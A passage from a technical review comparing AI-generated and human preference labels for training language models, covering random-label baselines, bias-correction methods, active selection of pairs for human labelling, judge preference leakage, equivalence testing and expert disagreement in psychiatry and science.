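| Random labels | The same pairs, with a coin toss for each label | The measure does not detect what the labels add |
| Imitation only | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses | The preference stage adds nothing measurable |
| Imitation of the labeller | Supervised fine-tuning on answers the labeller writes | The labeller's answers are as useful as its labels |

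In theory, random labels have no effect on DPO, because the chosen and rejected responses then have the same distribution, the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula is 1, and the best policy is the starting one. Results in practice can differ, especially with reinforcement learning. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test. Possible explanations are that Qwen had seen some of the test problems in pre-training and that the training algorithm amplified behaviors the model already had.

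Developers can't rely on a random-reward result from someone else's model, because the effect depends on both the model and the prompts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 received identical responses with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that random rewards on a broad range of prompts badly damaged a model's abilities. These experiments randomised rewards rather than preference labels, but a reward model trained on random labels would also give scores unrelated to quality. The model trained on random labels could therefore end up better or worse than the SFT model, and developers can only find out by running the test with the same policy and prompts. Galatolo and Beloucif include random labels among their baselines, along with the original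 labels and the SFT model.

The random arm also gives a scale for the result. If $S$ is a policy's score, the share of the human labels' contribution that AI labels reproduce is

$$\frac{S_{\mathrm{AI}} - S_{\mathrm{random}}}{S_{\mathrm{human}} - S_{\mathrm{random}}}.$$

Tao and Li did not train a policy on labels chosen by coin toss, but their two label sets with a quality gap close to zero gave scores of 3.91 and 4.01. If coin tosses would have given about 4.0, human labels contributed only about 0.6 of the 2.4-point gain. Labels that contributed half as much would have given a score of about 4.3, which is 0.3 below human labels. The standard error of the difference across five splits was 0.23, so the experiment could easily have missed a gap of that size. The tie is therefore compatible with AI labels being as good as human ones or a good deal worse.

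For the imitation arm, the safest design is to start every policy from the same model, trained on responses that neither set of labels selected. Otherwise the labels affect the starting model, as they did in Tao and Li's experiment, and comparing a policy with that model can make poor labels look good. A second imitation policy, trained on responses picked at random from the pairs, would show how much of the benefit comes from the selection and how much from the responses themselves.

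Training a policy to imitate the labeller is more a practical test than a scientific one. The labeller writes answers to the same prompts, at about the cost of labelling the pairs, and the policy learns to copy them. If this policy is as good as the one trained on AI labels, the developer can skip the preference stage, but the result would not show that the labels were bad. The test is less informative when the labeller is no better at the task than the policy, because copying the labeller's answers then has little benefit.

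Google's main comparison meets some of these requirements. On each task, the RLHF and RLAIF policies started from the same SFT model and human raters judged both, which avoids the largest weaknesses of Tao and Li's study. But Lee and colleagues did not train a reward model on random labels or train PaLM 2 XS to imitate summaries written by PaLM 2 L. On harmless dialogue, the 12-point difference between RLHF and RLAIF shows that the labels affected the results. On summaries, the only evidence of this is one test of two labelling prompts, and on helpful dialogue there is none.

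## Combining a few human labels with many AI labels

Most of the comparisons so far used only human labels or only AI labels for each task. A developer can also combine them. AI labels now cost a cent or two each, so the practical question is whether adding a small number of human labels still improves a policy trained with many AI labels.

Lee and colleagues tried mixing human and AI labels for summarization and saw no benefit. They sampled new summaries from the RLHF policy and the SFT model, collected AI labels from PaLM 2 L, and trained one reward model on both sets of labels. Raters preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. After length correction, the figures were 61% and 67%, and in a direct comparison the mixed-label policy won 48% of the time.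 The paper doesn't make clear whether PaLM 2 L labelled the new summaries or OpenAI's original pairs. If it labelled the original pairs, the AI labels added only a second judgment of each pair.

Most developers have few human labels, but Google already had them for the whole TL;DR dataset, so AI labels could add little. Lee and colleagues suggest two designs that might work better. One is to train a policy with AI labels first, then collect human labels on its responses and continue training with those. The other is to use far more AI labels than human ones.

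### Why more AI labels do not remove a bias

Suppose that people prefer the shorter of two summaries in 60% of pairs, but an AI labeller prefers it in only 40%. If a developer estimates people's preference from $N$ AI labels, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{N},$$

where $q$ is the AI labeller's rate of 0.4 and $b$ is its bias of 0.2. The second term is random error, which shrinks as labels accumulate. It corresponds to about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. The bias stays at 20 points however many labels the developer buys. Six human labels on randomly chosen pairs have a standard error of 20 points, so for this one quantity they are as accurate as an unlimited supply of AI labels.

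Using several models helps only if their biases differ, and those of the five judges in Yue and Vance's experiment did not. Adding a few human labels does not solve the problem either. If a reward model is trained on ten human labels and 1,000 AI labels for pairs like these, its loss is lowest when it predicts that the shorter summary wins 40.2% of the time, compared with about 40% with the AI labels alone.

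### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

Survey statisticians have long combined a cheap measurement of many cases with an accurate measurement of a few. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to DPO. They have the AI labeller judge the human-labelled pairs as well, measure how much the loss on those pairs changes when its labels replace the human ones, and subtract that change from the loss on the AI-labelled data.

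For pair $i$, with prompt $x_i$ and responses $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$, let $m_i$ be the first response's implicit reward under DPO minus the second's. A label $z$ is 1 if the labeller prefers the first response and 0 if not, and the DPO loss on the pair is $\ell_i(z) = -\log \sigma\big((2z-1)\,m_i\big)$. With $N$ AI-labelled pairs and $n$ human-labelled ones, the debiased loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell_j(\hat Z_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big[\ell_i(\hat Z_i) - \ell_i(Z_i)\big],$$

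where $Z$ is a human label, $\hat Z$ an AI label and $w_i$ a weight. The first sum is ordinary DPO on AI labels, and the second estimates the shift.

Since $\log\sigma(m) - \log\sigma(-m) = m$, the expression in square brackets equals $m_i(Z_i - \hat Z_i)$. Pairs where the two labels match therefore drop out of the correction, and each pair where they differ pushes the policy towards the response the person chose.

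To see the correction at work, take the summaries above, with the shorter one always listed first, and imagine a policy that can learn only a single value of $m$ for every pair. The AI labels favour the shorter summary in 40% of 1,000 pairs. On ten human-labelled pairs, people choose the shorter one six times and the AI labeller chooses it four times, so $Z - \hat Z$ averages 0.2. With all weights equal to 1, the loss is

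$$-0.4\log\sigma(m) - 0.6\log\sigma(-m) - 0.2\,m.$$

The slope of the loss is $\sigma(m) - 0.6$, so the minimum is at $\sigma(m) = 0.6$, where $m \approx 0.41$. Without the correction, $m$ would be about −0.41 and the policy would learn to prefer longer summaries. In practice, ten labels are far too few, because changing one label would move the target by 0.1.

The weights are for human-labelled pairs that come from a different source than the AI-labelled ones, such as an old public dataset. A labeller's bias on old responses may differ from its bias on the responses that matter, so the correction should count a pair more if the current model would be likely to write it:

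$$w_i = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_i^{(1)} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i^{(1)} \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y_i^{(2)} \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i^{(2)} \mid x_i)}.$$

If the current model is twice as likely as the old source to write one response and 1.5 times as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 2 × 1.5 = 3. Xia and colleagues estimate these ratios by training a classifier to tell the two sources apart. Because the weights can become extreme, the researchers keep them between 0.8 and 1.25, which also limits the effect of reweighting. In their test on summaries, reweighting raised the win rate by about half a percentage point, well within the margin of error.

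The number of human labels the method needs depends on the AI labeller. Under the stronger of two sets of assumptions in the paper, the error due to the limited human sample grows with $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. A labeller that disagrees with people half as often therefore needs half as many human labels for the same guarantee.

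The correction could also lead a large policy to overfit by memorising the few pairs where the human and AI labels differ. On those pairs, the correction keeps rewarding a wider gap in favour of the response the human preferred, without limit, whereas ordinary DPO rewards further widening less and less. The theory avoids the problem by assuming bounded rewards, and in the experiments Xia and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data.

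### A test with deliberate biases

Xia and colleagues tested the method on deliberately biased labels. For summaries, they used the small model Qwen3 1.7B with an added rule that the longer summary wins if it has at least five more words. For dialogue, the rule favoured a response if Qwen3 assigned it a much higher probability, which imitates a model's preference for its own style. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for the human labellers. The biased labels matched Haiku's on 63% of summary pairs and 67% of dialogue pairs.

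By default, Haiku provided clean labels for 20% of the training pairs, which was about 3,000 pairs for summaries. The uncorrected policy also trained on these labels, mixed with the biased ones. The table shows how often two judges preferred each policy's responses to those in the dataset, which were the posters' own summaries for TL;DR and the replies crowdworkers preferred for dialogue. GPT-6 Luna was not used for labelling.

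| Training labels | Summaries: Haiku | Summaries: GPT-6 Luna | Dialogue: Haiku | Dialogue: GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 49.9% | 48.8% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Mixed, uncorrected | 71.8% | 71.9% | 57.0% | 53.8% |
| Mixed, corrected | 74.6% | 74.1% | 59.7% | 55.4% |
| Clean throughout | 81.6% | 77.2% | 64.5% | 58.9% |

The correction closed 29% to 41% of the gap between mixed and clean labels. The 95% margins of error are about 1.1 points for summaries and 1.9 for dialogue, so the dialogue gains could be due to chance. The researchers also trained each policy only once.

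On summaries, the correction helped roughly as much as tripling the number of clean labels. The corrected policy with 10% clean labels won 73.4% of comparisons according to Haiku, while the uncorrected policy with 30% won 72.5%. According to GPT-6 Luna, the two were about equal. With only 5% clean labels, or about 740 pairs, the correction gained 2.4 points according to Haiku but just 0.4 according to GPT-6 Luna.

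The paper's second method, which corrects estimated preference probabilities during online training, was less dependable. When 30% of the labels were clean, GPT-6 Luna preferred its summaries in 63.5% of comparisons, compared with 68.8% for the uncorrected version.

Real human labels would probably make the correction less effective. Haiku's labels follow fairly consistent standards, but two people often disagree about the same pair, and random disagreement adds noise to the estimated shift. The experiment also lacks a policy trained only on the clean 20%, so it doesn't show how much the biased AI labels contributed beyond the clean ones.

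### Sending the hardest pairs to people

A developer with a small budget for human labels can also have people label the pairs that the AI labeller is most likely to get wrong. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives a rule for choosing which items to send to people under a fixed budget and an estimator that combines their answers with AI labels.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried a more practical version on HH and TL;DR. GPT-4o labeled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels. They then ranked the pairs by how far the reward model scored GPT-4o's choice above the alternative. A large positive gap means the label fits the general pattern of GPT-4o's choices. A gap near zero means the reward model learned no clear preference between the two responses, and a negative gap means it learned from other pairs to prefer the one GPT-4o rejected.

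If AI labels look reliable above a reward gap of, say, +2, the researchers reverse the labels of pairs below −2 without human review, and people start labelling from −2. The next reward model trains on the reliable-looking AI labels and the human labels, with each human label repeated several times to give it more weight. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the researchers use the last reward model to relabel the whole dataset for DPO.

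People labelled about 9,700 pairs in HH (6%) and 6,500 in TL;DR (7%). Accuracy on test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% on HH, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR. In a separate test of the parts of the method, five rounds without human labels left accuracy at about 75% on both datasets. Adding human labels, but not the extra weight or the filtering, raised it to only 76%.

The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred each DPO policy's responses to those of the SFT model.

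| Labels used for DPO | HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels on chosen pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human, cleaned | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| Human, original | 51.0% | 59.4% |

Choosing which pairs to have humans check clearly mattered. If GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of pairs, checking a random 6% of all pairs corrects only about 1.5% of the labels.

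The finding that 6–7% of human labels can match a full set is much weaker than it sounds, because the experiment used altered human labels. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed those that contradicted its predictions, which were 25% of the labels in HH and 20% in TL;DR. They did this to remove annotators' mistakes, and the cleaned labels did produce better policies than the originals. But the cleaned labels largely record one reward model's predictions, which another reward model can learn from a few examples far more easily than it can learn the judgements of many different people. The cleaning also required the full set of human labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

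The first and last rows of the table compare AI labels directly with the original human ones. The policies trained on them tied on both datasets, but on HH neither beat the SFT model, so the tie there is little evidence that the labels are equally good.

Ranking pairs this way can also miss consistent bias. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the same preference and gives those labels large positive gaps. The pairs then look reliable, so people never review them, apart from an initial check on fewer than 0.1% of the data. The method is good at finding labels that are inconsistent with the rest, whereas the correction by Xia and colleagues is designed for consistent bias. That correction needs human labels on a representative sample of pairs, because using the hardest pairs would distort the estimate of the average bias. A developer with a small budget should probably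 set aside some human labels for each method.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, checked or corrected the existing labels, and trained reward models on the 26 million pairs they kept.

In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds, people carefully labelled a small "gold" set and language models labelled a larger "silver" set. Each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair the reward model got wrong, they retrieved eight similar pairs from the unlabelled pool. They retrieved fewer when it was right but not confident, such as three when it gave the right answer a probability of 0.7. Several language models then labelled the new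 pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second stage covered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labeling. The researchers kept an existing label if it matched the prediction of a reward model trained only on the gold set and that of either the best reward model from the first stage or the language models. They also tried reversing the labels of the discarded pairs. When people checked samples, they agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones.

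Liu and colleagues repeated the eight rounds without the human labels to find out what those labels contributed. The table shows the reward model's average score on six benchmarks, using an earlier version of the data.

| Training data after eight rounds | Without human labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered pairs | 74.2 | 79.0 |
| Filtered pairs plus reversed ones | 74.5 | 83.0 |

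Without filtering, the score was 72.2. In a separate single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3.

These "human" labels involved a great deal of AI, however. Annotators had to use a search engine to check facts and could consult models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as long as they made the final decision themselves. They also saw a description of each pair, written by a language model, that set out what a good answer should contain. Another test shows how much this help mattered:

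| What the annotators had | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus the AI-written description | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search and language models | 74.2 |

Unaided people improved the reward model by 0.4 points. Each row used a different set of pairs, which alone could produce differences of up to 0.6 points, so this gain may not be real. The large gain came from people working with AI tools.

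The researchers also relabelled the gold set in several ways and compared the results with the original labels. Language models alone matched 75% of the labels on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. The full combination, including similar human-labelled examples, matched 93% and 84%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to people without AI tools, because the annotators who made the gold labels had used them. Even so, language models fell further behind on subjective questions, where no tool can look up the answer.

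These tests measured reward models rather than policies, so they provide limited evidence about training. For example, Melikidze and colleagues got worse policies when they used Skywork-Reward-V2 as a labeller, despite its high benchmark scores. The labelling models also date from 2024 and 2025. Liu and colleagues lacked the resources to run the latest reasoning models on all the data, and suggest that such models might make fully automatic labelling work better.

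The human labels were fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is less than half a percent of the final dataset. At the paper's estimate of 10 to 70 cents each, these labels would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

### What open datasets and recipes use

Most public preference data now come from language models. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 sources and put all the pairs with original human labels into the first stage. That stage and its starting data held only about a million pairs, so people had originally labelled at most about 3% of the total.

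Liu and colleagues also trained the same kind of reward model on each of the popular public datasets. The table shows results for six of these datasets, giving each model's average score over seven benchmarks and its score on one of the seven, which consists of human votes from the website Chatbot Arena.

| Training data | Who labelled it | Average | Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
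| Tulu 3 8B mixture | Mostly language models | 68.7 | 63.9 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 63.6 | 61.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 votes | People | 61.7 | 69.4 |
| HH, harmless half | People | 44.8 | 41.9 |

The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their labels, so the averages do not show which labels are better. The Chatbot Arena row is more informative. The model trained on votes from the site's own users predicted the site's votes better than models trained on any other dataset tested, but it was a poor reward model for most other purposes.

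Recent open recipes differ in how much they rely on people. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) takes its labels from Qwen 3 235B. The size rule that Geng and colleagues tested in 2025 needs no labeller. HelpSteer3, also from 2025, still uses human annotators, and Skywork-Reward-V2 uses people mainly to guide and check language models.

Skywork's annotators found that the best division of work between people and language models depends on the task. Language models with tools were faster and more reliable than people on mathematics and code, and were often the only affordable option for specialist questions. An ensemble of all the labelling models beat the finished reward model by 2.4 and 4.4 points on two benchmarks with objectively correct answers. On the Chatbot Arena votes, the reward model, which had learned partly from human labels, beat the ensemble by 4.1 points.

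## What the comparisons do not test

The table lists the main experiments in which researchers trained policies on AI labels, in most cases alongside a policy trained on human labels.

| Study | Task | AI labeller | Policy size | Who judged the policies | Human-label arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Summaries, helpful and harmless dialogue | PaLM 2 L | Undisclosed (PaLM 2 XS) | People | Yes |
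| *Constitutional AI* | Harmless dialogue | Pre-trained model or RLHF assistant | 52 billion | People | Yes, but with a different starting model and older pairs |
| Dubois and colleagues | Following instructions | GPT-4 | 7 billion | People | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Summaries, dialogue | PaLM 2 L | Undisclosed (PaLM 2 XS) | People, Gemini Pro | Yes, but only on old pairs |
| Mu and colleagues | Safety | OpenAI model with written rules | Undisclosed | The research team | Yes, but with different fine-tuning data |
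| Tao and Li | Dialogue, summaries | OPT-125M trained on human labels; GPT-4 | 1.3 to 13 billion | Reward model, GPT-4 | Yes |
| Afzali and colleagues | Dialogue, summaries | Small models trained on human labels | Up to 14 billion | Reward model | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Following instructions | GPT-4, Claude | 7 billion and others | The same model as the labeller | No |

Only two studies, by Lee and colleagues at Google and by Dubois and colleagues (AlpacaFarm), had both an off-the-shelf model and people label the same pairs and then had people judge the resulting policies. In the Google study, AI labels tied with human labels in two comparisons and won the third, while in AlpacaFarm human labels did better. Neither study had a random-label arm, and Google's results also depend on how one treats output length, the choice of checkpoints and the uncounted refusals.

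### No significant difference is not equivalence

Google's case for parity rests on win rates that did not differ significantly from 50%. A small enough experiment will give that result for almost any two policies. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* that a non-significant result alone does not show whether the effect is small or the measurement is imprecise.

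When two policies are about equally good, the 95% margin of error on a win rate from $n$ independent comparisons is

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 500 comparisons, the 95% margin of error is 4.4 percentage points, so an observed win rate of 50% is compatible with a true win rate from about 45.6% to 54.4%.

To show that two policies are equivalent, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore. Suppose they choose 5 points. The usual method, which Bao and colleagues applied to their own null results, is a pair of one-sided tests. One must reject the possibility that the true win rate is 45% or lower, and the other that it is 55% or higher. With 500 comparisons and a 5% error rate for each test, both succeed only if the observed win rate falls between 48.7% and 51.3%. Two identical policies would pass less than half the time. For an 80% chance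 of passing, the number of comparisons has to be about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.14}{\delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference they would ignore. That is about 860 comparisons for 5 points and 5,400 for 2 points.

Allowing a five-point shortfall from 50% may be too generous. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a policy wins 45% of comparisons with Google's RLHF policy, its advantage over the SFT model on summaries would be a fifth smaller than the RLHF policy's. That difference would be nearly half of the RLHF policy's advantage after correcting for length.

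It is hard to tell how precise Google's win rates are, because Lee and colleagues report about 18,000 ratings in total but don't say how many came from each experiment.

A footnote gives a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between the win rates of 71% for the large labeller and 68% for the small one. That implies about 1,500 choices for each policy, although the percentages are rounded, so the number could be from 900 to 3,500. With three raters per post, 1,500 choices would come from about 500 posts. The margin of error on a win rate would then be 2.5 points if the three raters chose independently and 4.4 points if they always agreed. They agreed moderately, so the margin is probably between those two figures.

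At the wider margin, Google's 50% result on summaries would pass a 5-point equivalence test, but its 52% result on helpful dialogue and its length-corrected 47% result on summaries would not.

Smaller tests are even less informative. Google noticed that the RLHF policy's summaries sometimes contained made-up facts and that the RLAIF policy's were sometimes clumsily written. It then had people rank 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence. The scores didn't differ significantly, but a win rate from 70 pairs has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Tao and Li had GPT-4 compare policies on 100 prompts, which gives a margin of about 10 points.

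These margins account only for uncertainty from the ratings. Google trained each policy once, and retraining with a different random seed would give a somewhat different model. If retraining typically moved the win rate by 2 points (an invented figure), the margin with 500 comparisons would grow from 4.4 to 5.9 points, and more ratings could not bring it below 3.9. An equivalence test therefore needs several training runs with each kind of label.

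None of this affects harmless dialogue much, where the gap was 12 points.

### Judges that share the labeller's tastes

Several of the studies used a model as the judge. If the judge tends to prefer the same responses as the AI labeller, it will favour the policy trained on that labeller's preferences, regardless of which policy people prefer.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of favouritism in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models to imitate each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained copies against each other on two public sets of questions.

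Let $W_{ii}$ be student $i$'s win rate when its own teacher is the judge, and $W_{ij}$ its win rate when the rival student's teacher is. The leakage score measures how far each student's result from its own teacher exceeds its average from both:

$$\mathrm{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i} + \frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right), \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}.$$

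If the students are evenly matched and both judges favor their own students equally, a score of 20% means that each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does.

The score was 23.6% for students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral 7B, 16.4% for those of Llama and Gemini, and about zero for those of GPT-4o and Llama. Partiality is therefore common but not universal.

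Imitation differs from RLAIF, but Li and colleagues also ran a test with preference labels. They trained Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o and Gemini label pairs of responses, and trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO. The last column shows each score as a win rate for evenly matched students.

| What the student received from the teacher | Leakage score | Win rate with its own teacher judging |
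|---|---|---|
| Answers to imitate | 23.6% | 62% |
| Preference labels, used for DPO | 5.2% | 53% |
| Four example answers in the prompt | −2.7% | 49% |

Student models picked up much less of the teacher model's preferences from its preference labels than from its answers. A shift of 2 or 3 points would not create a large false advantage for AI labels, but it could make them appear equal to human labels when they are slightly worse.

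The experiment by Xia and colleagues suggests that the shift can be somewhat larger. On summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the policy trained entirely on Haiku's labels a win rate 4.4 points higher than GPT-6 Luna did. For the SFT model and the uncorrected policy, however, the two judges' win rates were within about a point of each other.

Using a judge from the same family as the labeller only partly solves the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced the original judges with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are closely related to the teachers, the score for the imitating students fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell to 2.8%.

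The leakage score compares two models with each other, not with people, so a difference between them can mean that one is biased or that they apply different standards. Another of Li and colleagues' tests avoids this problem by using pairs of responses that people had already judged. One response in each pair came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4 made more errors in favour of the related models than against them, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 points. Adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples cut the difference to 7.3 points. Describing the problem in the prompt didn't help.

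The judges don't seem to recognise their own students' responses, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to pick them out. But a small classifier trained for the job could tell which of three teachers a student had learned from 82% of the time. Much of the effect comes from style and layout. When another model rewrote the responses to remove the style, one pair's leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was smallest on mathematics and larger on open-ended tasks such as writing, which are closer to the summaries and dialogue used to compare human and AI labels.

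Weng and colleagues had model judges and people rate the same policies, which is rare. Four models and three people compared a 7-billion-parameter policy's responses to 150 prompts before and after training with AI-judged rewards, without knowing which version wrote each response. The table gives the majority verdicts.

| Judges | Trained policy better | Tie | Original policy better |
|---|---|---|---|
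| Four models | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.3% |
| Three people | 50.7% | 40.7% | 8.7% |

The model judges reported a clear improvement more often than people did, but when people did not report one, they mostly called a tie. Among the pairs with a winner, people chose the trained policy 85% of the time and the model judges 83%. If a tie counts as half a win, the trained policy scored 71% with people and 75% with the model judges. The model judges therefore got the direction of the gain right and exaggerated its size only slightly. This is more reassuring than the result in AlpacaFarm, where simulated judges reported an improvement that people did not.

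The human raters in this test were not experts, and Weng and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic check too small to be conclusive. The test also did not include a policy trained on human labels. Nobody has yet shown how much model judges would favour a policy trained on AI labels over one trained on human labels for the same pairs. Anyone who already had both policies could measure this with little extra work by having people and several unrelated models judge the same responses.

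### Human preferences at second hand

An off-the-shelf model's labels may depend a good deal on earlier human labels. Most current chatbots were trained on human preferences before anyone used them to label data. When such a model picks the reply a crowdworker would have picked, it may be reproducing preferences it learned from its developer's labellers.

Google's study is a cleaner test than most because PaLM 2's ability to choose between summaries did not come from RLHF. PaLM 2's training data still included a lot of human writing, and presumably many opinions of other people's writing. The GPT-4 labels in AlpacaFarm and in Sharma and colleagues' experiments are harder to interpret because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences.

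The source of the labeller's judgement hardly matters to a developer who just wants a good policy, but it matters more for the claim that human labels are no longer necessary. If GPT-4 labels well because thousands of people labelled for OpenAI, its success shows that human preferences can be reused, which is useful but different from doing without them. Reuse would also work less well on tasks unlike those the original labellers saw, or where people's standards have since changed.

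A model's preferences can pass through a second model to a third. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a Mistral model learned from a teacher's answers and then wrote answers for a new Mistral model to imitate. The teachers favoured these second-generation students almost as strongly as the first generation. The leakage score was 19.3% when the new student learned from the same prompts and 22.3% when it learned from different ones, compared with 23.6% for direct students. These students imitated whole answers, and preference labels would probably pass on less. Even so, a developer who buys labels from a commercial model may also be getting the preferences of people who were hired by another company and followed instructions the developer has never seen.

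None of the studies in the table ran the experiment that would separate the two explanations. It would use two versions of one model, from before and after its training on human preferences. Both versions would label the same pairs with the same prompt, and researchers would train a policy on each set of labels. If the earlier version's labels worked as well as the later version's, the labeller's judgement would have to come mainly from its general training.

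### Short answers and expert judgement

The two main datasets test a narrow kind of judgement, because the responses are short and come from weak or old models. Any careful reader can check a TL;DR summary against its post in about a minute. Results on these datasets are weak evidence of how well a model would label long legal analyses, where only a lawyer might notice the important mistake.

Lee and colleagues urge "extreme caution" in medicine, law and employment, because a model trained on the labeller's preferences could amplify biases it learned from them. In those fields, they would treat labels from human experts trained to apply strict policies as the gold standard.

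Experts may not provide one, though. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction. The psychiatrists used detailed written scales for eight qualities, from empathy to potential harm, after practising together for 90 minutes.

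The raters still agreed poorly. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor. The raters disagreed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

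The differences were systematic. One psychiatrist gave 92% of responses a 2 out of 5 for being clear enough about the chatbot's limits. A colleague gave 170 responses a 4, and this psychiatrist gave 163 of them a 2. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist explained that a good response had to remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the response didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. Adding more psychiatrists with each view would not resolve this disagreement, and averaging their scores would produce a standard that neither holds.

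Raters might disagree less on preference labels than these figures suggest, because being stricter than another rater doesn't change which of two responses someone prefers. But the psychiatrists also seemed to weigh qualities differently. For one of them, scores for empathy and for clear limits rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.90), while for another they were nearly unrelated (0.05). These two would often disagree about which of two responses was better overall. Three people are too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

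Agreement with human labellers is an awkward test in a field like psychiatry, where experts can disagree. A model's labels could match one psychiatrist's closely and another's hardly at all, and neither agreement rate would show whether the model's labels were good.

Evidence from science instead suggests a need for human labels. Bao and colleagues asked scientists with recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the puzzles in their own papers. The scientists scored each hypothesis for novelty, feasibility, likelihood of being true and their willingness to pursue it. More than 5,000 of them supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

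Three models then rated hypotheses using the same instructions. No model's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The models rated almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, whereas the scientists gave weak ideas low marks. Telling one model to use extreme scores made little difference. Two of the models also rated machine-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, by 7.3 to 6.2 for DeepSeek R1 and 6.7 to 4.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a scale from 1 to 9.

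The comparison format helped only a little. When asked which of two hypotheses was more novel, models matched the scientist's preference 53–61% of the time, and their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question. A 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on the scientists' preferences did better than the leading judge models by up to 27%. It also predicted ratings better than one reviewer's judgement predicted another's.

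The scientists' labels evidently contained something that the off-the-shelf models lacked. Some of it may have been personal taste, since the scientists were more willing to pursue ideas that resembled their own work. A reward model trained on scientists' ratings also has an advantage when it is tested against scientists' ratings, as one trained on crowdworkers' labels does when it is tested against theirs. Nobody tested whether the hypotheses were true, so a model that disagreed with the scientists was not necessarily wrong. The judges were also models from 2025, and current ones may do better.

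Neither study trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, so they don't show whether AI labels produce worse policies in expert fields. Finding out would be expensive, because experts would have to label the training pairs and other experts would have to judge the results.

### What the labels are for

The psychiatrists' dispute raises the question of why anyone's preference should decide how a model behaves, which measuring win rates cannot settle. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for a label. A label may *extend* the designers' judgement to cases they have no time to consider. It may be *evidence* of a fact or of what a community thinks. Or it may carry *authority*, so that the designers have reason to follow it because of who gave it, even if they disagree.

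The table gives examples from the paper for each role, with a suitable way to test an AI labeller.

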